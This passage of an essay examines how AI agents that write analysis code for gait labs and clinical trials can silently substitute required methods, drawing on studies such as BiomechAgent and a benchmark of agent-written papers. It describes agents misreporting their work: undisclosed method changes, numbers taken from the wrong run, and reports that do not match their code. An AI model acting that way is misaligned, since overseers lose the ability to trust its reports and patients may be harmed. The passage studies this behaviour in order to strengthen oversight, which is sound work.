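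Smaller differences can still cross a clinical threshold. In a study of 18 healthy children that the same review covers, four common sets of equations gave hip moments within about 0.1 Nm/kg of one another. But scores on an index of how far a patient's joint moments depart from normal differed by up to 4.36 points, and clinicians treat a difference of 3.6 points as meaningful. At the knee, a 10 mm error can reverse the sign of the moment in slow walking, so a load that tends to bend the knee appears to straighten it.

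An agent can change the joint centre without choosing an equation, just by using different software. Many clinics use Plug-in Gait, the version of the "conventional gait model" in Vicon's motion-capture systems. An open-source Python package offers several versions of the same model. Version 1.0 is meant to reproduce Plug-in Gait, while later versions deliberately use a newer hip equation (by Hara and colleagues) and a different way of tracking the bones. An agent that writes Python and is told to use "the conventional gait model" could easily install the package and use a recent version.

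In *Comparison of Plug-in Gait and CGM2.3 models reveals systematic differences*, Thiel, Valtonen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of that switch. They recorded 24 healthy adults and analysed the same 72 walking steps with Plug-in Gait and CGM2.3, the open-source model. In the forward–backward plane, the peak hip moment was 49% higher with Plug-in Gait, while the peak knee moment was 31% higher with CGM2.3. A clinician could therefore reach different conclusions about which joint carries more load, depending on the software.

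The hip equation may explain only part of this gap, because the two models differ in several ways. One difference is the set of axes in which each model expresses its moments, but the gap remained when the researchers used the same kind of axes for both, and in places it widened.

Version 2.3 addresses known weaknesses of Plug-in Gait, so an agent could honestly call the switch an improvement, but it would be little help to a trial whose baseline visits used Plug-in Gait.

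### Calculating joint angles

Software describes the position of a joint as three rotations, which for the knee are bending, sideways tilt and twist. The measured size of each rotation depends on the order of the rotations and on where the software places the bending axis.

If the axis is slightly off, some of the bending shows up as tilt. Take a knee that only bends, like a door hinge, and an estimated axis that is 10° out. When the knee bends by 60°, the software reports a sideways tilt of

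arcsin(sin 10° × sin 60°) ≈ 8.6°

*Step‐by‐step insight into gait analysis* (Spallone, Mancini and colleagues, 2025), a guide for clinicians, gives the typical range of sideways tilt in an adult knee as 0° to 5°. A knee that moved as a perfect hinge would therefore appear abnormal. The false tilt is only 3.4° at 20° of bending, so the error grows and shrinks with each stride and looks like real movement.

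Thiel and colleagues found the same uneven pattern across angles. Their two models differed by about 4° in peak knee bending during walking, but by 17.8° in knee twist. Spallone and colleagues put the normal range of twist during a stride at 10° to 15°, so the difference between the software models was larger than that entire range. In a single-leg squat, the models differed by 29° in twist.

In Plug-in Gait, the distances from hip to knee and from knee to ankle also became shorter as people squatted. Bones do not change length during a squat, so a reviewer could catch this error without a second model. In version 2.3, these lengths stayed constant.

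### Deciding when the foot is on the ground

Software needs the times of heel strike and toe-off to measure stance (the share of a stride for which the foot is on the ground) or to average several strides. Force plates give these times directly, but someone must choose the force threshold, and published studies use 5, 10 or 20 N. Many recordings have too few clean steps on a plate, so software estimates the times from the movement.

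Caron-Laramée and colleagues compared three methods of detecting gait events. They recorded 9,114 steps from 25 healthy adults and 21 people with psoriatic arthritis on a treadmill with built-in force plates. All three methods found more than 99% of the events, so counting steps would not have revealed a problem.

| Method | Average heel-strike error | Average toe-off error | Stance (% of stride) | Stride length (cm) |
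|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force plates (reference) | | | 69.2 | 119.3 |
| Lowest points of heel and toe | 41 ms late | 100 ms early | 57.7 | 119.4 |
| Distance of foot from lower back | 1 ms early | 17 ms early | 68.0 | 119.3 |
| Height of heel relative to toe | under 1 ms late | 91 ms early | 61.6 | 118.7 |

Stride length hardly changes because it is the distance between consecutive heel strikes of the same foot. If a method marks both 41 ms late, the delays cancel. Stance time runs from heel strike to toe-off, so a late start and an early finish both shorten it. The first method underestimates stance time, which averages 882 ms, by about 140 ms. An agent that checked its work against stride length would conclude that all three methods were acceptable.

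Checking the stance results against a textbook value would be worse than not checking them, because it would favor the two least accurate methods. Those methods came closest to the normal figure that Spallone and colleagues give, about 60% of the gait cycle. The true figure here was higher, probably in part because many of the steps were slow.

The harm is greatest when the method changes between visits. Caron-Laramée and colleagues suggest treating a change of more than 40 ms in stance duration as real if the software uses the distance from the lower back. If an agent used that method in March and the height of the heel relative to the toe in June, measured stance duration would fall from 868 to 790 ms in someone whose walking had not changed, based on the averages in this study. That 78 ms drop is nearly twice the threshold.

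Event errors also affect the measured angles. *Impact of the Marker Set Configuration* points out that laboratories stretch every stride to the same length before averaging, so wrong events distort the averaged curves. When heel strike is marked 41 ms late, the reported "knee angle at heel strike" is the angle 41 ms after the actual heel strike, when the knee has already begun to bend.

It is less clear how much a patient's condition affects the errors. Caron-Laramée and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which 94% of events in seven healthy adults fell within 16.7 ms of the force-plate times. In four stroke patients, the share was 54% to 76%, depending on the method. By contrast, *An Evaluation of Three Kinematic Methods for Gait Event Detection*, which included children with cerebral palsy, reports that accuracy did not depend on the group. These samples are small, so a laboratory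 would do well to test its method on the kind of patient it treats.

### Combining movement with force

Most laboratories calculate joint moments using inverse dynamics. The software starts with the measured force under the foot, works up the leg one segment at a time, and calculates the moment at each joint that would account for the observed motion. Errors from the earlier steps combine in this calculation.

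In ordinary walking, the false acceleration from a poor filter causes only small errors. If a 3 kg lower leg falsely appears to accelerate at 3.8 m/s², the false force is about 11 N, compared with a body weight of roughly 700 N. Filtering matters more in fast movements. When a foot lands hard, the force plate records a spike as the leg decelerates sharply. If the software smooths the movement data heavily and the force data only lightly, it keeps the spike but removes the matching deceleration, and the difference appears in the calculated joint loads.

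Kristianslund, Krosshaug and van den Bogert (2012), in *Effect of Low Pass Filtering on Joint Moments From Inverse Dynamics*, compared filter settings on data from 123 elite handball players making sharp sideways cuts. With both movement and force filtered at 10 Hz, the mean peak hip flexion moment was 3.64 Nm/kg. Filtering the force at 50 Hz instead raised it by 63%, to 5.92 Nm/kg. The filter settings also affected which players appeared to be at risk. With mismatched filters, 20 players had a knee moment more than one standard deviation above the mean, and only 11 of them still did when the filters matched.

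Kristianslund and colleagues recommend using the same filter for movement and force data, but the choice does not always matter much. *Incline and decline running alters joint moment contributions* filtered movement at 6 Hz and force at 50 Hz, repeated the analysis with matching filters, and found no major effect on its main results. Many published procedures still specify different cut-offs, such as the 6 Hz and 30 Hz that the hip dysplasia study used for walking. An agent might follow the recommendation and "correct" such a procedure, and the new results could not be compared with the old ones.

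The force plate is another source of uncertainty. Camomilla and colleagues cite a study in which a shift of up to 1 cm in the point where the force acts changed peak moments by 14% on average. An agent could cause such a shift by misaligning the coordinate systems of the plate and the cameras.

At this stage, some laboratories report the external moment, which the ground force produces, and others report the internal moment, which the muscles produce to oppose it. The two are equal in size and opposite in sign, so a reader who knows which one the agent reported can convert it. This difference is as harmless as the change from letters to five-letter steps in the eye study.

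### An agent that devised its own gait analysis

In the comparisons so far, people chose each method on purpose. Cotton and Leonard (2026), in *BiomechAgent*, tested what an AI agent does when it has to find a method itself. They built the agent for clinicians who do not write code. A user types a question, and a language model writes Python that fetches joint movements from a laboratory's markerless recordings, analyses them and draws plots. The agent's standing instructions include some biomechanical formulas and expected ranges for results.

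The researchers asked the agent 310 questions. For measures of walking, the correct answers came from a pressure-sensing walkway whose data the agent could not see, and most numerical answers had to be within 10% of the correct value. In one version, the agent had to detect foot contacts with its own code. In the other, it could call GaitTransformer, a separate model that the laboratory had already trained and validated for this task.

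| Type of question | Own code only | With the validated tool |
|---|---|---|
| Counting foot contacts | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Temporal measures, such as stride time | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Timing of gait events | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Speed, step length and stride length | 3 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Left–right asymmetry | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Overall, the agent answered 5 of 50 questions correctly with its own code and 32 of 50 with the tool. It failed every time it had to count foot contacts, even though the scoring allowed an error of one. Yet it got 96% of plots and nearly all database queries right. A clinician who had watched it produce several good plots would have had little reason to doubt the stride time it reported next.

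Cotton and Leonard did not require a particular way of detecting foot contacts, so none of this was disobedience. The scores show how poor an improvised method can be, and a clinic would get an improvised method if an agent abandoned a validated tool and wrote its own. The scores come from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025. Current models would probably write better code, though nobody seems to have repeated the test with one.

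Some of the errors that remained with the tool arose because the agent did not always use the walkway's exact definition of step length. The walkway measures steps in the coordinates of its own mat. The agent did not have these coordinates, so it was instructed to approximate them by comparing heel positions with the pelvis's direction of movement.

The definition of step length matters most for the patients whose walking is worst. Suppose one program measures a step along the direction of travel and another measures the straight line between the heels. If a patient takes 60 cm steps with the heels 10 cm apart sideways, the two programs report 60 and 60.8 cm. If a patient takes 30 cm steps with the heels 20 cm apart, they report 30 and 36 cm. If the agent switched from the first definition to the second between visits, the second patient's steps would seem to have lengthened by a fifth.

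More prescriptive questions often helped. When Cotton and Leonard asked, without specifying a method, which of two people had had a stroke, the agent relied on walking speed and chose the wrong person. They then told it to use only ordinary walking trials, compare the left and right ranges of motion, and treat a difference above 15% as a sign of stroke. It followed the method and got the right answer. They acknowledge that if the questions become prescriptive enough, the person asking supplies the intelligence instead of the agent.

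Cotton and Leonard use the agent regularly in their own work but advise against using it to track a standard set of gait measures over time. They say it may be able to write the analysis and apply it to several trials, but "it will perform a different analysis the next time the question is asked". For a laboratory that compares measurements from March and June, this may be a bigger problem than a constant error, which would cancel when someone subtracts one visit's measurements from the other's.

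They also mention that if GaitTransformer is unavailable, the agent will detect foot contacts with KinTwin, another of the laboratory's models, if it has access. This fallback is useful in exploratory work, but it would be a method substitution under a procedure that names GaitTransformer. Removing the alternative models would prevent this switch, but an agent that can write code can still write its own replacement method.

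### Where the numbers are regulated

There appears to be no documented case of an AI agent replacing the required method in a regulated movement analysis. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because an unreported substitution is hard to notice and few people have looked for one.

Movement data serve as evidence in drug trials. For trials in patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, who can still walk, the European Medicines Agency accepted a measure called stride velocity 95th centile as a secondary endpoint in 2019 and as a primary endpoint in 2023. Patients wear a sensor in daily life, and software calculates the speed of each stride. The endpoint is the speed that only the fastest 5% of strides exceed.

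Because the endpoint depends on the fastest strides, a small change in stride detection can move it. In a recording of 1,000 strides, the endpoint is roughly the speed of the 50th fastest. Suppose an agent replaces the stride detector with its own, which mistakes 25 jolts of the leg for very fast strides. The endpoint then becomes the speed of about the 26th fastest real stride, and the patient seems to have become faster. The average speed would change much less, so someone who checked only the average could easily miss the error.

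The US FDA has cleared camera-based and wearable systems for measuring movement in patients. Each clearance applies to a particular product and its intended use, including the software that turns raw signals into results. Many systems let users export the raw positions, but the clearance does not cover a knee angle that an AI agent recalculates from them.

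## Why an undisclosed change does more harm than a disclosed one

Suppose an agent recalculates a patient's knee angle with its own code instead of the approved software. If the agent discloses this in its report, the laboratory can run the approved software and compare the two angles. If it doesn't, the new angle goes into the patient's record beside the old ones, and nobody has a reason to check it. The angle may be equally wrong in both cases, but people will probably rely on it for longer if the change is undisclosed.

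There are five arguments that an undisclosed change does more harm than a disclosed one, some stronger than others. Readers assume the result came from the required method. The agent can repeat its mistake across many studies, and a new trial has no known answer to check the result against. The result also loses some of its value as evidence, and doctors may act on it before anyone notices the change.

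### A silent change looks like compliance

Suppose that an agent runs 200 analyses and replaces the required method in 10 of them without saying so, and that reviewers catch 30% of such changes. The reviewers find three and miss seven, so 3.6% of the 197 analyses that pass use a method nobody approved, compared with 5% before the review. Passing review is therefore only slightly reassuring. If the agent had disclosed all ten changes and someone had followed up each one, none would have passed as compliant.

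The benefit depends on that follow-up. If readers looked into only half of the disclosures, five changes would go unexamined, which is not much better than seven. But later readers would still know about those five changes and could often work out their effects. For example, a reader who knows that the agent carried forward the last recorded values of patients who dropped out can check the dropout rates and judge the probable direction of the error.

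Reviewers can also miss a substitution because the new method is sound. In the experiment where Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing views on immigration and other topics, reviewers read summaries about as detailed as a published methods section and judged whether any major error made the estimate untrustworthy. An AI reviewer passed 137 of 160 analyses (86%), and a majority of the human reviewers passed 31 of the 40 they examined (78%), although the analyses often supported opposing conclusions. The reviewers had no analysis plan to compare with, so the experiment doesn't show that they would miss a breach of one. But it suggests that asking whether a method is sound is a poor way to find out whether it is the required one.

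It is less clear whether agents make hidden changes harder to trace. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) argues that analysts once had to make an effort to avoid leaving a trail of discarded analyses, whereas prompting an AI assistant leaves no auditable record by default. Miao and colleagues point out that an agent can log every model it fits, which human analysts rarely do. Both can be right, because tracing a change depends on whether someone turned on logging and kept the files.

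A policy that asks for disclosure may not achieve much by itself. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* cites an analysis of 5.2 million papers in which 70% of journals had policies on disclosing AI use, but only 0.1% of papers published after 2023 explicitly disclosed any. That analysis covered people disclosing their use of AI, not agents disclosing a change of method.

### Real numbers from the wrong analysis

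Looking for a report's numbers in the agent's output will catch a number the agent invented, but not a real one it took from the wrong analysis.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied how often each of these happens, using a public benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-up papers on 15 open problems in physics, chemistry and related fields. An AI judge had assessed each of the 135 papers four times, for 540 judgments in total, and only 21 papers passed its integrity checks. The table shows how often papers failed some of those checks.

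| What the judge checked | Share of checks failed |
|---|---|
| The paper's description matches the code | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
| The paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| The agent kept to the method it had stated in advance | 27% |
| The paper reports results selectively | 5% |
| The code contains hard-coded results | 1% |

Most failures were mismatches between what the paper reported and what the agent did, and obvious cheating was rare. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. Another reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

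The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Leaving out 45 that were settings or extraction errors, 158 came from the result the paper described and 53 did not. Of those 53, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and only six were missing from the files. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers put the misattributed share of unsupported numbers at 81%. (The sample deliberately included many numbers that were easy to verify, so 53 out of 211 is not an error rate.)

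In one paper, the agent reported a standard deviation from another run as the error of its own method. In another, it gave the proposed method a score that belonged to the baseline. A reported cost multiplier of 1.57 matched only a log entry for a step that took 1.57 seconds.

Searching the files for the reported value alone would have accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It accepted only seven of the 53 but failed to confirm about half of the correct numbers, so an unconfirmed number needs further checking but isn't necessarily wrong.

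The same thing could happen in a trial even if the agent ran the required analysis. Suppose it fits the required adjusted model and an unadjusted one, then prints the unadjusted hazard ratio labeled "adjusted". The code follows the plan and the number is in the log, but the reader gets the result of a different method.

None of the benchmark's tasks was clinical, and the research team labelled the numbers itself. The pass rate also depended on the judge. On a sample of 30 papers, the original AI judge passed six and a second passed 12. Among the agents, GPT-6 Astra never failed the check that its description matched its code, while six of the nine agents failed it 56% to 84% of the time.

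### One mistake across many studies

Random errors tend to cancel when someone averages many studies, but an error that all the studies share does not. If each study has a random error with standard deviation σ and the agent adds the same bias b to every estimate, the typical error of an average over n studies is

√(b² + σ²/n)

The second term shrinks as n grows and the first stays the same. The table uses made-up values of 0.10 for σ and 0.05 for b.

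| Studies averaged | Random error left | Shared error left | Chance that a 95% confidence interval contains the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 29% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1% |

The bias hardly matters in a single study, but a review that pools 100 studies with the same bias produces a narrow confidence interval that almost always excludes the true value. If 100 analysts had each made unrelated mistakes, many of those mistakes would have cancelled out.

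Agents do repeat themselves. Every unguided Code run excluded the same eyes, and one system got the same hospital cases wrong three times out of three. But this step is weaker than the table suggests, because the same faulty code can bias results in different directions. Carrying forward last values can make a drug look better than it is in one trial and worse in another, depending on who drops out. Agents also vary, and only half of the guided eye runs had inaccurate hazard ratios. Human analysts share mistakes too, for instance when they all accept the same software default.

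When several studies share a mistake, a reviewer who finds it in one can look for it in the others. If the reports disclose the method, the reviewer can group the studies by method and see whether the results differ. Otherwise, the reviewer has to reopen the code of every study, and some of that code may no longer exist.

### No answer key

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* notes that real practice has no established answer like the one in the eye test, so a hospital that got 1.26 instead of 1.43 from new data would have no reason to be surprised.

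Plausible answers from the same data can vary widely. For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 agent-written analyses that had passed their AI review. The middle 95% of results ranged from 5.3 standard errors below zero to 2.9 above, so the data could support a strong negative effect or a significant positive one. That range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis. A randomised trial leaves fewer choices open than a survey does, so the range would usually be narrower, but it could still be wide enough for a substituted method to go unnoticed.

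Nobody knows a drug's true effect, but a second statistician can check a trial's analysis by following the plan independently and comparing the results. That would catch most substitutions that matter, but it takes time, and people are more likely to do it when something in the report has made them suspicious.

### The right number with less behind it

Suppose an agent fits the planned model and gets a p-value of 0.08, then tries another model, gets 0.04, and reports only the second result. In a different trial, the plan named the second model, and the result is also 0.04. The two reports look identical, but the chance of a false positive was 5% in the trial that followed its plan and up to 9.75% in the one where the agent had two tries.

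Under the international guidance on clinical trials, which Australia's medicines regulator reproduces in *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (TGA, 2024), only planned analyses count as confirmatory. Investigators should also state in the study report when during the trial they made decisions about the method.

The timing of a change matters because some changes are not chosen to suit the result. For example, if an agent misread an age limit before any result existed, the false-positive rate may be unaffected. Readers can ask for the log and check the timing only if they know the method was changed.

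Some statisticians hold that evidence depends only on the data and the model, regardless of the order of events or what the analyst tried before. Even on that view, a reader has to know which model the agent used.

### Decisions that come before outcomes

A trial result can set a dose, change a drug's label or help to clear a device. If the result is wrong, patients' outcomes may reveal the error, but slowly. Suppose a dose is too high and raises the rate of a serious side effect from 2% to 3%. A study would need about 3,800 patients at each of two doses to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In ordinary practice there may be no second group for comparison, and each case will look like a known side effect.

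Errors are even harder to correct in surgery. A surgeon planning an operation on a child's leg may rely partly on joint angles from a gait analysis, and the two software models compared earlier differed by 17.8° in knee twist. The surgeon can't operate on the same child once using each model's angles and compare the results.

The step from a substituted result to patient harm has the least direct evidence, because the tests of agents ended with a report or a score and none followed a result through to a patient. Regulators can reanalyse the data, and doctors rarely change treatment because of one trial, but these safeguards work best when someone knows what to look for.

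### How often human researchers do the same

Human researchers also change their plans without saying so. In late 2015, the *COMPare* project checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks against their protocols or registry entries. The team counted declared changes as correct, so its results describe undisclosed ones.

The team found at least one undeclared discrepancy in 58 of the trials (87%). The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and reported only 55% of their planned secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes each without saying they were new. Checking a trial took between one and seven hours. The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, but the journals published only 23 of the letters, typically after about three months, so readers did not always learn of the discrepancies.

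*Evidence of unexplained discrepancies between planned and conducted statistical analyses* (Cro, Forbes and colleagues, 2020) is a better comparison for changes of method than *COMPare*, which looked at which outcomes trials reported. The 2020 review covered trials from six journals, and 89 of those trials had a public plan for the main analysis. In 54 of the 89 (61%), the published analysis had at least one unexplained discrepancy from the plan. The discrepancies affected the statistical model in 31 trials, the choice of patients in 28, the adjustment for patient characteristics in 23 and the handling of missing data in 16. Only two trials had a change explained in the publication itself, though others had changes recorded in a later version of the plan.

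Some of these discrepancies would not count as method substitutions. Of the 31 trials with a discrepancy in the model, 15 had departed from the plan. In the other 16, the plan had left the choice open and the investigators had filled the gap. A separate statistical analysis plan seemed to help. Unexplained discrepancies appeared in 48% of trials that had one and 74% of trials that didn't.

Other reviews also found frequent changes, but many do not show how many were undisclosed. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 articles and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Of the 89 articles in the full review, 57 did not report whether the studies had disclosed their changes. In psychology, *When Things Don't Go According to Plan*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes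 a check of 23 papers with registered plans. All but two had deviated from their plans, and only one had fully disclosed its deviations.

People also seem to select among methods. Miao and colleagues compared the human teams' results on immigration with their 4,392 agent analyses. Of the human teams' statistically significant results, 40% fell among the most extreme 5% of the agent analyses, compared with 16.7% of the agents' own significant results. This is consistent with selective reporting, although a human team might have had a good reason for an unusual model.

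An agent that silently changed the method in 5% of trials would therefore compare well with published medical research. That doesn't excuse the agent, because journals and regulators consider the human rates a problem too. But a hospital choosing between an agent and a statistician should compare how often each departs from the plan and how often each discloses it.

### When the agent's method is better

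The best argument for replacing a required method is that the analysis plan can be wrong. In the eye study, for example, the reference model violated one of its assumptions, and two runs corrected the problem although the instructions didn't call for it.

Such a repair can matter to patients. Suppose an operation doubles the death rate in the first six months and halves it afterwards. A Cox model that reports one hazard ratio for the whole period could give a value near 1, so the planned analysis would find no difference. A model that allowed the ratio to change over time would show the higher death rate in the early months.

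*When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) argues that not every deviation is a problem. A deviation can make a test more severe (more likely to expose a false claim) or less severe, and it can also make the conclusions more valid. Good reasons to deviate include unforeseen events, mistakes in the plan and violations of untested assumptions. Some journal editors, including one who called pre-specification "not an altar at which to worship", made similar arguments to *COMPare*.

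*COMPare* answered that investigators may change their plans if they declare the changes in the paper. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* is partly a guide to reporting deviations, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Having a better method is no reason to hide the change, because readers can't give the result credit for an improvement they don't know about.

An agent that finds a fault in the plan can still run the planned analysis, report the fault and propose an amendment. If the analysts don't yet know which patients received which treatment, the investigators can adopt the new method and keep the protection of blinding. Under TGA guidance, a change to the main features of the analysis at that stage goes into a protocol amendment, and smaller changes go into the statistical analysis plan. After unblinding, an amendment can document the change, but readers can't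 rule out that someone chose the method for its result. The new analysis should then be reported beside the planned one and labelled as exploratory.

Waiting for a statistician's answers can delay the work. If an agent asks ten questions one after another and each takes a working day to answer, a job of a few hours takes two weeks. Asking the questions together would save most of that time, but some only come up after others have been answered. In an urgent safety review, waiting could be worse than using an unapproved method, and a provisional result with a clear warning would be more useful than none. If the planned model won't run, the agent has no planned result to report while it waits.

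The rigidity of following the plan is perhaps the more serious drawback. In the surgery example, the main result would still be "no difference", and a doctor who read only that result would miss the early deaths. This is a good reason to print the failed assumption next to the main result and not in an appendix.

Investigators can reduce both harms by writing a fallback into the plan, though only for problems they foresee. For example, the plan could say that if a specified test shows the hazard ratio isn't constant, the analyst will compare average survival time over five years instead. Before the trial, statisticians can simulate how often the whole procedure would give a false positive, which they can't do for a change that an agent invents halfway through.

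## What regulators require of the method, the software and the record

A fallback written into the plan is one of the few ways to change a trial's analysis method without departing from the plan. Regulators expect the organisation to document and justify almost any other change, whether a person or an AI agent made it. Most of the current rules predate AI agents that can write analysis code, but they still apply to an organisation that uses such agents. The organisation must follow the approved method and report any departures, show that its software is fit for its use, and keep records that let others check that it has done so.

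### Following the plan and reporting departures

Under ICH's current guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), sponsors should decide in advance which patients an analysis will include and give a reason for every exclusion. After unblinding, they should depart from the planned analysis only in exceptional circumstances, and they should justify any departure and describe it in the trial report. In a trial, the run that lost 169 eyes would have failed on the first point, because nobody had a reason for excluding them.

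E9(R1), the 2019 addendum to ICH's statistical guideline, ties the analysis to the estimand. If the team handles an unforeseen event in a new way, it should explain how this changes what the trial estimates. So if an agent drops everyone who stopped treatment, the report has to give the number of patients dropped and explain that the estimand has changed.

These guidelines allow new code, which statistical programmers have always written for each trial. Under E6(R3), sponsors should document quality control of the programming and produce outputs that a reader can trace to a dated program, and an agent's script can meet the same standard.

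The duty to report departures works less well, because people can report only the departures they know about. Finding an unnoticed mistake depends on quality control, and under E6(R3) the sponsor decides how thorough that should be.

E6(R3) also requires sponsors to keep the programming records behind the outputs in trial reports, but this may not cover analyses that were run and never reported. If an agent fits five models, reports one and deletes the scripts for the other four, the sponsor still has the program behind the reported result but has lost the evidence that the agent chose among several. Keeping every script would close this gap and take very little effort.

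In warning letters published in April 2026, the FDA cited some investigators for failing to follow trial protocols (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA warning letters target marketers of unapproved weight loss drugs*). Such letters usually concern how doctors enrolled and treated patients, and none appears to concern an AI agent that changed a statistical model.

### Showing that software is fit for its use

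For trials, ICH's E9 guideline calls for reliable statistical software and available documentation of its testing, including for programs written in-house. The FDA clarified in 2015 that it does not require any particular package, but it wants sponsors to document the software they used, including the version. An agent can therefore switch from R to Python without breaking an FDA rule, provided that the plan allows it and the submission reports the switch. A version number is enough to identify a published package, but not a script the agent has just written. For the main efficacy analyses, the FDA also asks sponsors to submit the programs themselves, which lets its reviewers compare the code with the plan.

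The rules for device manufacturers are harder to reconcile with the use of an agent. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality regulation has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to validate the software in their production and quality systems before first use and, as appropriate, after changes. In guidance from 2002, the FDA describes validation partly as evidence that the software's requirements "can be consistently fulfilled". If an agent tests 200 batches of a device and writes a new script for each, the manufacturer arguably has 200 new programs to validate.

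The obvious solution is for the agent to write the script once and for the manufacturer to validate it, lock it and run it on every batch. The agent then acts as a programmer and is no longer part of the production system. The manufacturer loses the agent's ability to adapt to each batch, but preventing unplanned adaptation is much of the reason for validating software.

The FDA's 2025 guidance on "computer software assurance" reduces the validation work for low-risk software. The manufacturer identifies what the software is for, judges whether a failure could foreseeably compromise safety, chooses tests suited to that risk and records the results. Informal testing may be enough for a program that sorts training records, but not for one that decides whether a pacemaker lead has passed its strength test. This approach assumes that the manufacturer can state what the software will do, which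 is difficult for an AI agent that can run any command.

A manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise certain future changes to the algorithm in an AI-enabled device. The manufacturer has to describe the changes and how it will test them, so this route can't cover a method that an agent invents while processing a patient's data.

For drugs, the most relevant text is a draft, the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). As Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, explains, the draft proposes a seven-step process for judging whether a model's output is credible for a specific "context of use". The sponsor:

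1. states the question that the model will help to answer;
2. defines the context of use, meaning the model's role and scope;
3. assesses the risk;
4. plans how to establish credibility;
5. carries out the plan;
6. documents the results and any departures from the plan;
7. decides whether the model is adequate for that use.

Risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. An agent that computes a trial's main result on its own would score high on both. If a statistician independently programs the same analysis, the agent has less influence and the risk is lower.

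The draft framework has two weaknesses for agents that write analysis code. First, an agent writes a new program each time, so a sponsor could show that it used the right model in 50 test analyses and still not know what it did in the 51st. Second, the draft excludes AI that only makes work more efficient, such as help with drafting a submission, if it does not affect patient safety or the reliability of results. A sponsor might put code-writing in that category, but this would be hard to defend for the code behind a primary endpoint, where one wrong variable can change the main result.

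The July 2025 draft of *Annex 22*, by the international inspectors' body PIC/S and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), proposes a much stricter approach for drug factories. It would add rules on AI to the guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), covering only models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other applications, qualified staff would be responsible for checking that the outputs suit their purpose.

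An agent that analyses test results to decide whether a batch can be sold would clearly fall under this ban. The status of a locked script that an agent wrote earlier is less obvious. The script gives the same output every time and did not learn its function from data, so it looks like ordinary software. However, the draft does not settle whether asking a language model to write such a script counts as using the model in a critical application.

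Under the draft, a model would also have to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A company would therefore need to know how often its own analysts depart from the required method, and few companies have probably measured this.

Companies could test a model less if a person made the final decision, but they would then have to monitor that person's performance and keep records of the review. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, consultant Sachin Bhandari shows why checking outputs one at a time may not be enough. A client's AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing deviations, and the quality team found each rating plausible and approved it. A comparison of months of ratings showed that one site had never received a "high". The developers had trained the tool on a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did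 packaging, and the tool gave events lower ratings when it could not find words such as "sterile".

### Keeping a record of what changed

The FDA's regulation on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, requires secure, time-stamped audit trails that record when operators create, change or delete a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry. In 2003, the FDA said it would not enforce some of Part 11's own validation and audit-trail requirements while it reconsidered them, but companies must still keep the records that other regulations require.

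The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) covers computerised systems in drug manufacturing. Under it, manufacturers should consider, based on risk, whether to build an audit trail into a system. They should document the reason for any change to relevant data, review audit trails regularly, and change a system or its configuration only through a defined procedure.

An agent can meet the requirement for a data audit trail and still replace the method. In the eye test, an audit trail of the dataset alone would have shown no problem, because the error was in the formula. The rule on controlled changes to the system is more useful, but only if the organisation treats the agent's code, instructions and model version as part of the system.

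It can also be unclear who made a change. If an agent works through a statistician's account, the audit trail will show the agent's actions as the statistician's. ICH's definition of an audit trail in E6(R3) is better suited to agents because it covers automated actions as well as manual ones. The documented reason for a change is also a weak point, because an agent can always write a plausible one.

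The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, also requires "high-risk" systems to record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. But EU law requires sponsors to keep a trial's master file for at least 25 years. A sponsor that kept the agent's logs for only six months could lose them before the trial finished.

Many agents that analyse trials will probably not count as high-risk, because the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses does not include trial statistics. AI-enabled medical devices, however, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements as well as the device rules, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed one route into the high-risk category. According to its recitals, an AI system is not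 a "safety component" if its maker intends it solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or efficiency.

### Reprocessed chromatography results

Regulators had to deal with unexplained method changes in chromatography long before AI agents. Chromatography separates a drug sample into its components, which appear as peaks on a trace. Software measures the area under each peak to calculate the amount of each component. An analyst can reprocess the same trace with different settings, for example by moving the point where a peak ends. If the limit for an impurity is 0.10%, a small adjustment could turn a failing 0.11% into a passing 0.09%.

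Under the FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity, a laboratory that reprocesses chromatography needs a written procedure for doing so and must keep every result for review, not only the final one.

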